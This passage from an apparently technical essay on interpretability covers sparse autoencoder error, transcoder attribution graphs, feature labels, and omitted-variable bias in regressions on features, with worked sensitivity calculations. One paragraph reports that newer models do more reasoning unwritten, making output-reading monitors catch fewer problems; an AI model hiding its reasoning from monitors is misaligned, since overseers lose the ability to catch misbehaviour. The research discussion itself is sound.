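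Massive activations also affect which features look important. Researchers often rank features by how much the loss rises when they delete each one. In five of the models, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features on average had no close match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. Each training run builds the main direction from a different group of features whose other components cancel, so deleting one of them upsets the cancellation and raises the loss. A regression on such a feature would describe something specific to one training run. Delisle and Tan avoided most of these cases by excluding features that point even slightly along the main direction, after which 77.5 to 96 percent of the top 50 had a match.

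### Dark matter

The reconstruction error might be harmless noise, or it might contain features that the dictionary has not learned. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate these possibilities. They took about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, fitted a linear map B that predicts the error e from the activation h, and tested it on activations held back from the fit. This splits the error in two:

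e = Bh + n

Bh is the linear error and n is the nonlinear error. If the dictionary lacks a feature that the network stores along some direction, the feature's whole contribution ends up in e. A linear map can recover that contribution from h as long as the direction does not overlap too much with others, so missing features should appear mostly in the linear error.

About half of the error vector was linearly predictable, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 percent across dictionaries. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear probe explaining 70 to 95 percent of the variance in its squared length over most of the range, and more than 90 percent in the best cases. Researchers can therefore tell which tokens a dictionary will reconstruct badly, but not what the reconstruction will leave out. Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

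In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity (the average number of active features). Engels and colleagues infer that the features still to be learned are in the linear error, and that larger dictionaries may never remove the nonlinear error. The second inference assumes the trend continues beyond the sizes they tested. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the one trained on linear error, and its features scored about five points lower on interpretability. These differences fit the theory but are small. A better method for choosing feature strengths cut the total error by 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

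The network uses the nonlinear error. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. This result is an average over ordinary text, and a small error can still largely determine a particular output, as in the invented example.

The split also matters for regressions on concepts. Because B is fitted by least squares, n does not correlate with any linear function of h on the data used for the fit. A linear probe's reading is a linear function of h, so if the output responds linearly to n, the slope δ in the omitted-variable formula is zero and n cannot bias the probe's coefficient on those data. Engels and colleagues do not make this argument, and it could fail on a new dataset or in a regression with nonlinear controls. It does not apply to dictionary features,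 because an SAE sets weak strengths to zero, which makes each strength a nonlinear function of h. In one dictionary, the reconstruction predicted half of the variance in n, although some of that is because n is calculated from the reconstruction.

Later work supports the idea that some of the error consists of missing features. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries on 195,000 medical questions and answers, and these explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries trained on general text. The linear part of the error was also smaller. The medical dictionaries had the advantage of being tested on their own subject, but this advantage is partly what the idea predicts, because a dictionary with a limited number of features can cover a subject more fully when it doesn't have to cover others. O'Neill and colleagues also report that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every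 London borough, although a dictionary with 34 million features had features for only about 60 percent of them.

### Error in transcoders and attribution graphs

Many recent attribution graphs use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of several later ones. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports that its transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain about 70 to 80 percent of the variance and have a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95. On the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', the GPT-2 graph had a replacement score of 0.77.

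Completeness is higher partly because it measures each step separately. If features supply 95 percent of the influence at each step, then about 81 percent (0.95⁴) of the influence passes through four steps without going through an error term. Neither score includes the effects of features or errors on attention patterns, because researchers hold those patterns fixed. The graph shown to readers is also smaller than the one scored. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, for example, keeps only enough features to account for 80 percent of the effect on the final logit.

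A 20 percent shortfall on one prompt does not determine how biased the regression coefficient is. If the error terms add the same amount to the logit on every prompt, the regression's constant absorbs it and the coefficient does not change. But a smaller contribution that varies with the concept can change the coefficient a great deal. To find out which case applies, researchers would have to build graphs for many prompts and measure how the error terms' contribution varies with the feature.

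### Features without good labels

A dictionary can reconstruct an activation well using features that nobody can interpret. If the goal is an explanation in words, these features are still part of what is left unexplained. The replacement score can account for them if only features grouped under a name count towards it, as in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. Unlabelled features then lower the score, as error terms do.

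To measure this directly, one would keep the well-labelled features at their true strengths, delete the rest and check how much of the output stays the same. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement. In the closest test, Paulo and Belrose asked whether the labels contain enough information to replace the features. Their transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active on any token. One language model wrote a one-sentence label for each feature, and another, Llama 3 8B, used only the label and a new text to predict how strongly the feature would be active. Paulo and Belrose then replaced the real strengths in Pythia with the predicted ones.

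The resulting loss was about the same as the loss from replacing the block's output with zeros. Even using predictions only for the features with the best labels, and the true strengths for the rest, gave a loss only slightly lower than deleting the best-labelled features.

False alarms were the main problem. Predictions based on the labels correctly marked inactive features as inactive about 80 percent of the time. At that rate, more than 6,000 inactive features would seem active on each token, compared with 32 that really are. Even at 99 percent, there would be over 300 false alarms per token. Paulo and Belrose reduced the false alarms by rescaling the predictions to match how often each feature is really active, but this also removed many correct predictions. The result comes from one layer of a small model, with a fairly weak model making the predictions, so better labels and predictors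 could do much better now. It still shows that a label can describe a feature's strongest examples correctly and be a poor substitute for the feature in a regression.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to turn an activation into text and a second to turn the text back into an activation. The reconstruction error directly measures how much of the activation the text leaves out. But the training does not explicitly reward explanations for being faithful or understandable, so the two models could come to rely on details of wording that mean nothing to a human reader, much as a concept bottleneck model can leak information through its scores. The error would then understate how much a reader is missing.

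### What dictionaries are good for

SAEs have done badly in several large comparisons with simpler methods. In one that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers built classifiers for 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers using SAE features did no better than those using the raw activations. In another, covering 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected concepts better than an SAE did, and prompting and finetuning were better at making a model include a given concept in its answers.

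Peng and colleagues argue that these results concern known concepts, where the researcher starts with a concept and wants to detect or change it. A reconstruction contains less information than the activation it came from, so a classifier built on it starts at a disadvantage. They acknowledge some good results with known concepts, but SAEs have done better at discovering unknown ones, such as what makes people click on a news headline. "Unknown" here means only that the researcher could not have specified the concept beforehand.

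If this is right, dictionaries are well suited to finding possible omitted variables. A researcher who regresses the output on a truth probe could search the dictionary for features that correlate with both, and add them as controls. The search can find only what the dictionary has learned, so the researcher still has to treat the error term separately.

Poor choices of feature may also explain some of the failures. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five of the 50 features ranked most important. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded features aligned with the main direction, it worked 9, 32 and 4 percent of the time respectively, which is still unreliable.

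Other researchers doubt that dictionaries are needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own neurons are understandable with better tools. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main job, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. These percentages count neurons, not behaviour, and they depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Using neurons would eliminate the reconstruction error in the feedforward blocks, since the network itself computes with neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that a related study, also from Goodfire, found that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9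 percent. As with loss recovered, a small average change could hide a large change in a particular output.

A complete explanation remains far off, even for tiny networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest of its test models that the Alignment Research Center more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers put substantial effort into understanding a model with 432 parameters but did not succeed. By December 2025, when it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main goal in favour of directly useful problems.

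Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Another is that researchers need to investigate real cases of misbehaviour and find out what influenced a particular decision. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that translating activations into text is proving easier. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

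## Stating a claim about a feature as a regression

An R² shows how much of the variation in a model's output a set of concepts explains, but not how much each concept contributes. To measure each concept's contribution, researchers have to turn a claim such as "the truth feature makes the model answer 'True'" into a coefficient in a specific regression. The result can change with the outcome, controls and inputs they choose, how they measure the feature, and which quantity they want the coefficient to estimate.

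### A worked example

Suppose a model judges factual statements, and the outcome y is its logit for "True" minus its logit for "False". Let d be the strength of a dictionary feature labelled "this statement is true" (a number here, not a direction), and let x be a second named concept, the familiarity of the statement's subject. The network also uses an influence u that nobody has named. In this invented case,

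y = 0.5d + x + 1.5u

The variables d, x and u each have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is 0.4 between d and x, 0.3 between d and u, and 0 between x and u. If d rises by one while x and u stay the same, y rises by 0.5, so the true coefficient on d is 0.5.

A researcher who regresses y on d alone gets a much larger number. Because d has variance 1, the slope equals the covariance of d and y:

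slope on d = 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 1.35

The variance of y is 0.25 + 1 + 2.25 from the three variables plus 0.4 + 0.45 from their correlations, or 4.35 in total. R² is therefore 1.35² / 4.35 = 0.42.

Adding x as a control removes the bias that comes from omitting familiarity. The part of d that x does not predict is d − 0.4x, which has variance 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Its covariance with u is still 0.3, so the slope of u on d, controlling for x, is 0.3 / 0.84 = 0.357. The omitted-variable formula then gives

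slope on d = 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.357 = 1.04

| Variables in the regression | Slope on d | Slope on x | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1.35 | – | 0.42 |
| d and x | 1.04 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| d, x and u | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The control helps, but the slope on d is still about twice the true value. The slope on x is now wrong too, even though x and u are uncorrelated. Among statements with the same d, those with a higher x tend to have a lower u, which pulls the slope on x below 1.

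### Which quantity to estimate

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term estimand for the exact quantity that would answer a question. In their main example, refusal, one can ask about association (whether an activation predicts refusal) or about intervention (whether replacing the activation changes how often the model refuses). Whether a given change would have made the model refuse one particular harmful prompt that it answered is harder still to establish. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported, although verbs such as "encodes" may only be conventions of the field.

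In the worked example, the association between the truth feature and the output is 1.35, while the effect of moving the activation is 0.5. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, define such an effect for any edit Δ to the activations H:

effect = average over inputs of Δ · ∇F(H)

Here F is the rest of the network's computation and ∇F is its gradient, so the formula describes small edits. The paper also gives a minimal example in which association and effect differ. An activation has two coordinates that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The slope on the first coordinate is 1, but changing that coordinate alone does not change the output.

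The difference was large in the four real models they tested. For features that a statistical importance test had selected, the effect of moving the activation was typically only 2.8 to 4.6 percent as large as the slope. Guo and colleagues prove that the gap always splits into three terms:

change implied by the slope − effect of the edit = curvature + omitted variables − covariance of edit and gradient

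The curvature term compares the slope across inputs with the average gradient. The last term is zero when the edit is the same for every input, as when researchers add a fixed vector to the activation. For those edits, the omitted-variable term was typically 41 to 59 percent as large as the slope, and the curvature term was 58 to 92 percent as large. Omitted variables are therefore a large part of the gap in real networks, but a bound that covers only them would still miss much of it.

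A researcher may instead want the effect of changing the concept in the text. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) measures this by comparing a classifier's output on a restaurant review with its output on a version that somebody rewrote to change one aspect, such as the food. A change to the text can affect the output through every route, including unnamed ones. Suppose that rewriting a false statement as a true one raises d by 1, and also raises u by 0.3 because the network computes u partly from the statement's truth. Then y rises by 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.95. If x also rises by 0.4, y rises by 1.35, and the slope without controls is the right answer. The influence through u is part of the text's effect, although it would bias an estimate of the feature's effect.

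### Choosing the outcome, feature, controls and inputs

A logit difference suits a linear regression better than a probability does. When the model chooses between two answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 moves the probability from 50 to 88 percent, but raising it from 4 to 6 moves the probability only from 98.2 to 99.8 percent. A slope on the probability would therefore depend heavily on how confident the model already was. If the claim is about the network, the outcome should be the network's output, not the correct label or a person's rating. As Lin and colleagues point out, labels can depend on things that are not in the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. These can affect a logit only through the text.

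The feature needs a fixed definition that includes the token position where researchers read it. Guo and colleagues read features at the last position, as many probes do. For about a third of the selected features in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the slope implied that deleting the feature would change the output very little, while the gradient implied a real change. Almost all of these features were active only at earlier positions and affected the output from there.

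The label on a probe may also be wrong. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that accompany the concept but are not necessary for it. In that case, even an unbiased coefficient would measure the effect of something other than the named concept. Researchers should also choose the feature on one set of inputs and estimate its coefficient on another, because a feature picked for its strong slope tends to have a weaker slope on new data. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 for estimation.

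Good controls are concepts that vary with the feature and might influence the output. To estimate the effect of moving a feature at one layer, researchers should read the controls at the same layer or an earlier one, because a control from a later layer may carry part of the feature's own effect. In the extreme, controlling for the final logit difference would reduce the coefficient on d to zero. When researchers want the effect of changing the text, even a control from the same layer can be a mistake if the rewriting changes it. Pfeuffer and colleagues draw a similar distinction for brain scans. Whether the effect of a scan on a predicted disorder should include brain differences that come with age depends on what the researchers want to know.

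The set of inputs matters as much as the variables, because it determines the correlations. With the same network but another set of statements, the slope on d with x as a control would be −0.04 if the correlation between d and u were −0.3, and 0.5, the true value, if the correlation were zero.

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, show that a direction meant to capture one concept can instead track something correlated with it. They looked for directions that distinguish singular from plural subjects, using training data in which 95 percent of singular subjects appeared in simple sentences and 95 percent of plural ones in sentences with a relative clause. The difference between the two groups' average activations correctly classified 93 percent of new sentences that followed the same pattern, half of those without the pattern, and 6 percent of those with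 the pattern reversed, which shows that the direction was tracking sentence structure instead of number.

Mixing different tasks can create similar problems. Guo and colleagues grouped their prompts by task, correct answer and length in tokens, because a slope fitted to all the prompts for a task mostly reflected differences in answer and length. The drawback is that each group contains few inputs.

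### Why the remainder explains all the variance that is left

Researchers can save the activations that contain u, whereas the economist has no measure of ability, but nobody knows which combination of those activations matters or what to call it. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) describes neural networks as "fully observed, deterministic systems".

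This has a useful consequence for a regression. Let S be the network's whole state at one layer, meaning the activations at every token position. All later computation starts from S, so the logit difference is an exact function of it:

y = F(S)

The feature and controls also come from S, so whatever they leave unexplained must depend on the rest of S, or on a nonlinear effect or interaction that a linear regression misses. If the remainder includes all of that, the feature, controls and remainder together determine y exactly. In the worked example, u explains all of the 46 percent of the variance that d and x leave unexplained, so the partial R² of u given d and x is 1.

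Economists treat it as an extreme scenario when an omitted variable explains all the remaining variation in the outcome, because some of the unexplained variation in wages, for example, is luck or measurement error unrelated to that variable. For a logit, this is the normal case. The size of the bias then depends on one remaining unknown, which is how closely the remainder varies with the feature once the controls are in the regression.

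Even in a deterministic network, the coefficient on d depends on which parts of the state stay fixed when d changes, so researchers have to specify them. Otherwise any number β would fit, because y always equals βd plus a remainder y − βd. Guo and colleagues prove a related result that if the inputs never vary the activations in some direction, functions that agree on every recorded activation can have any slope in that direction. Their test groups had at most 11 prompts each, so the activations within a group varied in at most 10 dimensions, and nearly all of a typical edit lay outside those dimensions. Researchers with access to the network can avoid this problem by computing the gradient, which a regression on recorded activations and outputs does not use.

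The argument can fail in several ways:

- **Sampled tokens.** If the outcome is the answer the model happens to produce, sampling adds noise that no part of the state can explain. Suppose the model answers "True" with probability 0.9 on half of the statements and 0.1 on the other half. The variance of the answer is 0.25, of which 0.09 is chance, so the state can explain at most 64 percent.
- **Missing positions.** If researchers define the remainder as the rest of a single activation and leave out the other token positions, it may explain only part of the variance that is left.
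- **Outside access.** People who use a model through a company's interface usually see sampled text and cannot record activations. They may not even know whether every request went to the same version of the model with the same hidden instructions.

### Two meanings of "orthogonal"

Showing that the remainder is orthogonal to the concepts does not rule out bias, though researchers sometimes argue that it does. This is true, for different reasons, whether "orthogonal" means that two directions are at right angles, as in geometry, or that two variables are uncorrelated across a set of inputs, as it usually does in statistics.

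If a and b are two directions, the covariance of their readings a·h and b·h is

covariance = aᵀΣb

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. A right angle means only that aᵀb = 0. Every pair of perpendicular directions has uncorrelated readings only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which would require activations to vary equally in all directions. Real activations are far from that, which is why the truth and famous-city directions in the earlier example could vary together. Karlekar and colleagues even make use of this fact. Their method learns a shared direction for a concept and, for each type of input, a second direction perpendicular to it that also helps to predict the concept.

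Whether two directions are perpendicular also depends on the inner product used to measure angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a framework in which concepts that can change independently have roughly perpendicular directions, but only under a suitable inner product. The same directions may not be perpendicular in the network's ordinary coordinates.

The residual from a least-squares regression is orthogonal in the statistical sense. Least squares chooses the coefficients that make the errors uncorrelated with every variable in the regression, so this is true even when the coefficients are badly biased. In the worked example, the residual from the regression on d and x is

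y − 1.04d − 0.79x = 1.5(u − 0.357d + 0.143x)

Although u has a correlation of 0.3 with d, the residual's correlation with d is exactly zero, because the regression has moved the part of u that d predicts into the coefficient on d. A researcher who checks the residuals for a linear trend in d will therefore never find one.

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem shows that adding the residual as a control doesn't help either. Let C be a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each named concept, plus a column of ones, and let Q contain any additional variables. Regressing y on C and Q gives the same coefficients on C as regressing y on C̃, the part of C that Q does not predict. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) notes that this is pure linear algebra that requires no assumptions about how the data arose, and that statisticians have known it since 1907.

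The proof is short. Write the fitted regression as

y = Cb + Qg + e

where e is uncorrelated with both C and Q. Multiply each side by C̃ᵀ. The term with Q disappears because C̃ is uncorrelated with Q, and the term with e disappears because C̃ is a combination of columns of C and Q. Since C̃ᵀC = C̃ᵀC̃, what remains is

C̃ᵀy = C̃ᵀC̃b, so b = (C̃ᵀC̃)⁻¹C̃ᵀy

Suppose Q is what remains of some other variables after regressing them on C. Then Q can't linearly predict any of C, so C̃ = C and b = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀy. These are the coefficients from regressing y on C without Q.

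In the worked example, let v = u − 0.357d + 0.143x, the part of u that d and x do not predict. Adding v to the regression raises R² from 0.54 to 1, but the slope on d stays at 1.04. Adding u instead also raises R² to 1, and gives the correct slope of 0.5. The two regressions make identical predictions on every input, so goodness of fit cannot show which one gives the truth feature the correct slope.

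Researchers can also remove a control at the wrong stage. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that controlling for x requires removing it from d before the regression, whereas removing it from y is optional. Some methods instead remove x from the predictions afterwards. Regressing y on d alone gives predictions of 1.35d, and taking out the part that x predicts leaves 1.35(d − 0.4x). These predictions are uncorrelated with x, but the coefficient on d is still 1.35 instead of 1.04. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that in nonlinear models, too, predictions made uncorrelated with a covariate after training can still contain omitted-variable bias.

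### MCCE and its pseudo-concepts

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, try to correct for unnamed concepts using exactly this kind of residual. They explain the output of sentiment classifiers for restaurant reviews with four concepts (food, service, noise and ambiance), and leave out one or two of them to imitate missing labels. They then take a vector H for each review from the last layer of a language model and remove everything that the remaining concepts predict:

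pseudo-concepts = (I − P)H

Here P is the matrix that projects onto the named concepts. The last step is a linear regression of the classifier's output on the named concepts and pseudo-concepts together. Gao and Chen reason that the pseudo-concepts add information the named concepts lack, without causing collinearity.

Unobserved concepts do cause bias, but under least squares these pseudo-concepts can't remove it. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the coefficients on the named concepts stay the same whatever H contains. Correcting a coefficient requires the part of the missing concept that overlaps with the named ones, which the projection removes.

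MCCE nevertheless had a lower error than the S-Learner, a baseline that uses only the named concepts. The error is the average distance between the estimated and actual change in the classifier's output when someone rewrites a review. For a BERT classifier, it was 1.02 for MCCE and 1.29 for the S-Learner with two concepts missing, and 0.99 and 1.10 with one missing. MCCE also did better for RoBERTa and Llama 3 classifiers. Gao and Chen attribute the improvement to reduced bias.

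A likelier explanation is the way they calculate the estimates. For both methods, they take the explainer's prediction with the changed concept and subtract the classifier's real output on the original review. In a linear model this equals

estimate = coefficient × change in the concept + (prediction for the original review − real output)

The term in brackets is the explainer's error on that review, which is unrelated to the concept's effect. Pseudo-concepts reduce this error by helping to fit each review, so they can improve the score without changing any coefficient. In the original S-Learner, Abraham and colleagues subtract one of the explainer's predictions from another, which cancels the error, and Wu and colleagues do the same.

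In the worked example, an input with d = 0, x = 0 and u = 1 has output y = 1.5, and raising d to 1 increases y by 0.5. A regression on d and x predicts 1.04 for the changed input. Subtracting the real output of 1.5 gives an estimated change of −0.46, which is wrong by 0.96. With v in the regression, the prediction is 2.54 and the estimated change is 1.04, which is wrong by 0.54. The slope on d is 1.04 in both regressions, so subtracting two predictions would have given 1.04 from either one. Across all inputs, adding v reduces the root-mean-square error from 1.52 to 0.54, though the bias in the slope does not change.

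Other differences between the methods may also contribute to the advantage. The S-Learner is a logistic regression, while MCCE is linear. MCCE's formula for a single review also recalculates the pseudo-concepts after the concept changes, so they may shift. Scoring both methods by the difference between two predictions, with the pseudo-concepts held fixed, would show how much of the advantage remains.

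The pseudo-concepts improve prediction. When Gao and Chen trained MCCE, with one concept missing, to predict star ratings directly, it matched the BERT classifier's score of 0.72. Using H in place of its residual would change the coefficients, but might not improve them. If the output is a linear function of H, as logits often are at the last layer, H alone explains all of the output and the coefficients on the named concepts fall to zero.

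### Using the label as an instrument

*Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) borrows a different method from econometrics, instrumental variables. An instrument is a variable that correlates with the variable of interest but is independent of the confounder. The part of the variable that the instrument predicts is therefore free of confounding.

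They applied the idea to concept bottleneck models, using 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 312 concepts. The surroundings in a photograph sometimes misled annotators. One marked a pelagic cormorant's back as definitely green, a score of 1, apparently because of the image's colour and reflections, although the average score for the species was 0.12.

Their correction uses the species as the instrument. They replace each photograph's concept scores with the averages for its species, train a network to predict those averages from the photograph, and then predict the species from the network's estimates. For the cormorant's back, this gave a more sensible score of 0.11. The correct species was among the top five guesses for 49.3 percent of photographs, up from 39.5 percent. That improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. A list of 312 species averages is close to a code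 for the species, so training on it would probably improve accuracy even if the concepts became no more faithful.

The method assumes that the confounder is independent of the label, which is plausible for reflections, but an unnamed concept that drives the output violates this assumption by definition. In the worked example, if the variables are jointly normal, the average value of d for a given y is (1.35 / 4.35)y, or 0.31y. A network can predict 0.31y perfectly from activations that determine y. Regressing y on that prediction then gives a slope of 1 / 0.31, or 3.2, which is more than six times the true effect and much worse than the uncorrected estimate of 1.35. Bahadori and Heckerman designed the method to clean up concept labels, not to estimate this coefficient. Estimating it would require an instrument that shifts d without shifting u, and the most direct way to get one is to change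 d on purpose.

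## How strong an omitted influence must be to overturn the claim

A researcher who cannot yet deliberately change a feature can still calculate how strong an omitted influence would have to be to overturn the claim. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) shows how to do this using only an ordinary regression table, with no assumptions about how the omitted variable is distributed.

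The omitted-variable formula gives the bias as γδ, but plausible values of γ and δ are hard to judge for an influence that nobody has named. Both also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Doubling every value of the omitted variable doubles δ and halves γ. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore rewrite the formula with two partial R² values, which have no units and lie between 0 and 1.

### The bias formula in partial R²

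Let d be the feature, x the named controls and r the omitted variable. The derivation uses what is left of each variable after a regression removes the part that others predict:

- d̃ and r̃ are what is left of d and r after removing what x predicts.
- ỹ and v are what is left of y and r after removing what d and x both predict.

By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, δ is the slope of r̃ on d̃, and γ is the slope of ỹ on v. Any such slope equals a correlation times a ratio of standard deviations:

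δ = corr(d̃, r̃) × sd(r̃) / sd(d̃)

γ = corr(ỹ, v) × sd(ỹ) / sd(v)

Squaring these correlations gives the two partial R² values. The omitted variable explains a share R²_D of the variance in the feature that the controls leave unexplained. It explains a share R²_Y of the variance in the outcome that the feature and controls leave unexplained.

One more step removes r from the formula altogether. The R² between two variables is the same in both directions, so d̃ explains a share R²_D of the variance of r̃. That leaves sd(v) = sd(r̃) × √(1 − R²_D). Multiplying γ by δ then gives

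|bias| = √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × sd(ỹ) / sd(d̃)

The ratio on the right comes from the regression the researcher has already run. It equals the standard error of the feature's coefficient times √df, where df is the degrees of freedom (the number of inputs minus the number of fitted coefficients). The formula gives the size of the bias but not its direction.

The truth-feature example shows the formula at work. There the slope on d is 1.04 with familiarity as a control, and 0.50 once the regression includes the unnamed influence u. The correlation between d and u is 0.3, and familiarity leaves 84 percent of the variance of d, so R²_D = 0.3² / 0.84 = 0.107. Since u explains everything that d and x leave over, R²_Y = 1. The residual standard deviations are 1.417 for the outcome and 0.917 for the feature. Then

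|bias| = √(0.107 / 0.893) × 1.417 / 0.917 = 0.346 × 1.546 = 0.54

which is the difference between 1.04 and 0.50.

R²_D can have a much larger effect than R²_Y. R²_Y can never exceed 1, which limits how much it can weaken the claim, but R²_D / (1 − R²_D) grows without limit as R²_D approaches 1. This ratio is 1 when R²_D is 0.5, 9 when R²_D is 0.9, and 99 when R²_D is 0.99.

### The robustness value

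To find out when the bias is as large as the coefficient itself, write the coefficient in the same form. Let P be the feature's own partial R² with the outcome, given the controls, and let

f² = P / (1 − P)

The size of the short coefficient is f × sd(ỹ) / sd(d̃), so the bias can cancel it exactly when

√(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) = f

Someone with only a printed table can get f by dividing the coefficient's t-value (the coefficient over its standard error) by √df.

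Many pairs of R²_Y and R²_D satisfy this equation. To get a single number, Cinelli and Hazlett set the two equal. If both are R, the condition becomes R² = f²(1 − R), a quadratic whose positive solution is the robustness value:

RV = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

An omitted variable cannot reduce the coefficient to zero if its partial R² values with the feature and the outcome are both below the robustness value (RV). If both reach RV, it can, provided that adjusting for it moves the coefficient toward zero. If only one reaches RV, the researcher has to use the bias formula to find out whether the variable is strong enough.

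A claim can fail well before its coefficient reaches zero. Replacing f with f/2 gives the strength that would halve the coefficient. In the truth-feature example, P is 0.31 and f is 0.67, so the robustness value is 0.48 for reducing the coefficient to zero and 0.28 for halving it.

A further version asks when the coefficient would stop being statistically significant. It first subtracts an allowance for sampling error from f:

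f_α = f − t* / √(df − 1)

Here t* is the critical t-value, about 1.96 for a 95 percent confidence interval in a large sample. Replacing f with f_α in the formula for RV gives the strength at which the interval would include zero. If f_α is negative, the interval already includes zero and the robustness value is 0. Cinelli and Hazlett give a separate formula for extremely strong results, where f is greater than √(df − 1) / t*.

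### The Darfur survey

Cinelli and Hazlett demonstrate the method on a 2009 survey of Darfur refugees living in camps in eastern Chad. The Sudanese government and an allied militia had attacked civilians in Darfur in 2003 and 2004. They examine whether physical injury made people more or less willing to make peace, using data on 1,276 people who had been in their villages during an attack. With controls for village, gender and several other characteristics, injured people scored 0.097 higher on average on an index of attitudes towards peace that runs from 0 to 1 (t = 4.18, 783 degrees of freedom).

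The attackers had little information about individuals, so injury within a village may have been close to random. But bombs may have hit the centre of a village more often than its edges, and people in the centre may have held different views. How strong would these differences have to be to overturn the claim?

From the table, f = 4.18 / √783 = 0.149, so P is 0.022 and the robustness value is 0.139. An omitted influence, such as living in the centre, would have to explain 13.9 percent of the remaining variance in both injury and attitudes to remove the effect. Making the effect statistically insignificant would take 7.6 percent of each. An influence that explained 10 percent for injury and 15 percent for attitudes would be below 13.9 percent on one and above it on the other. By the bias formula, it would cut the estimate to 0.014 and the t-value to 0.6, leaving almost none of the effect.

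Judging whether any influence is that strong requires knowledge of the attacks. Cinelli and Hazlett use gender as a comparison because it was one of the few things the attackers could see. They decline to name a robustness value that counts as safe. They write that 15 percent would be hard to call reassuring in a poorly controlled study, because the researcher has no grounds for ruling out influences of that strength. Most claims about features in networks have the same problem, since little is known about what else varies with a feature.

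The R and Stata package sensemakr does all these calculations. It can start from a fitted regression or from just a coefficient, its standard error and the degrees of freedom, so readers can test results whose authors did not. Cinelli and Hazlett found a formal sensitivity analysis in only four of the 64 papers with a non-experimental causal design that three leading political science journals published in 2017. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Challenges in Statistics* that empirical researchers had still not widely adopted such methods. Nobody seems to have published such robustness values for the coefficient on a probe or a dictionary feature.

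### When the omitted variable explains everything that is left

Cinelli and Hazlett recommend reporting a second number, for an extreme scenario in which the omitted variable explains all the outcome variance that the regression leaves over. With R²_Y = 1, the condition for removing the effect becomes

R²_D / (1 − R²_D) = f² = P / (1 − P)

and therefore R²_D = P. The omitted variable removes the effect once it explains as large a share of the feature as the feature explains of the outcome. In the Darfur survey, that is 2.2 percent, compared with a robustness value of 13.9 percent.

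For survey data, Cinelli and Hazlett consider the scenario where R²_Y is 100 percent usually too cautious, and they suggest also plotting the results for 75 and 50 percent. This scenario is normal for a logit, because the network's state determines the output exactly.

The robustness value makes a result look safer than it is in this situation. The robustness value is the R that solves R² / (1 − R) = f², while the extreme threshold is the R that solves R / (1 − R) = f². Since R² is never larger than R, the robustness value is never smaller than the threshold. The relative gap is widest for weak features, because for small f the robustness value is close to f and the threshold is close to f².

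| Feature's partial R² (also the extreme threshold) | Robustness value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| 0.04 | 0.18 | 4.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.2 |

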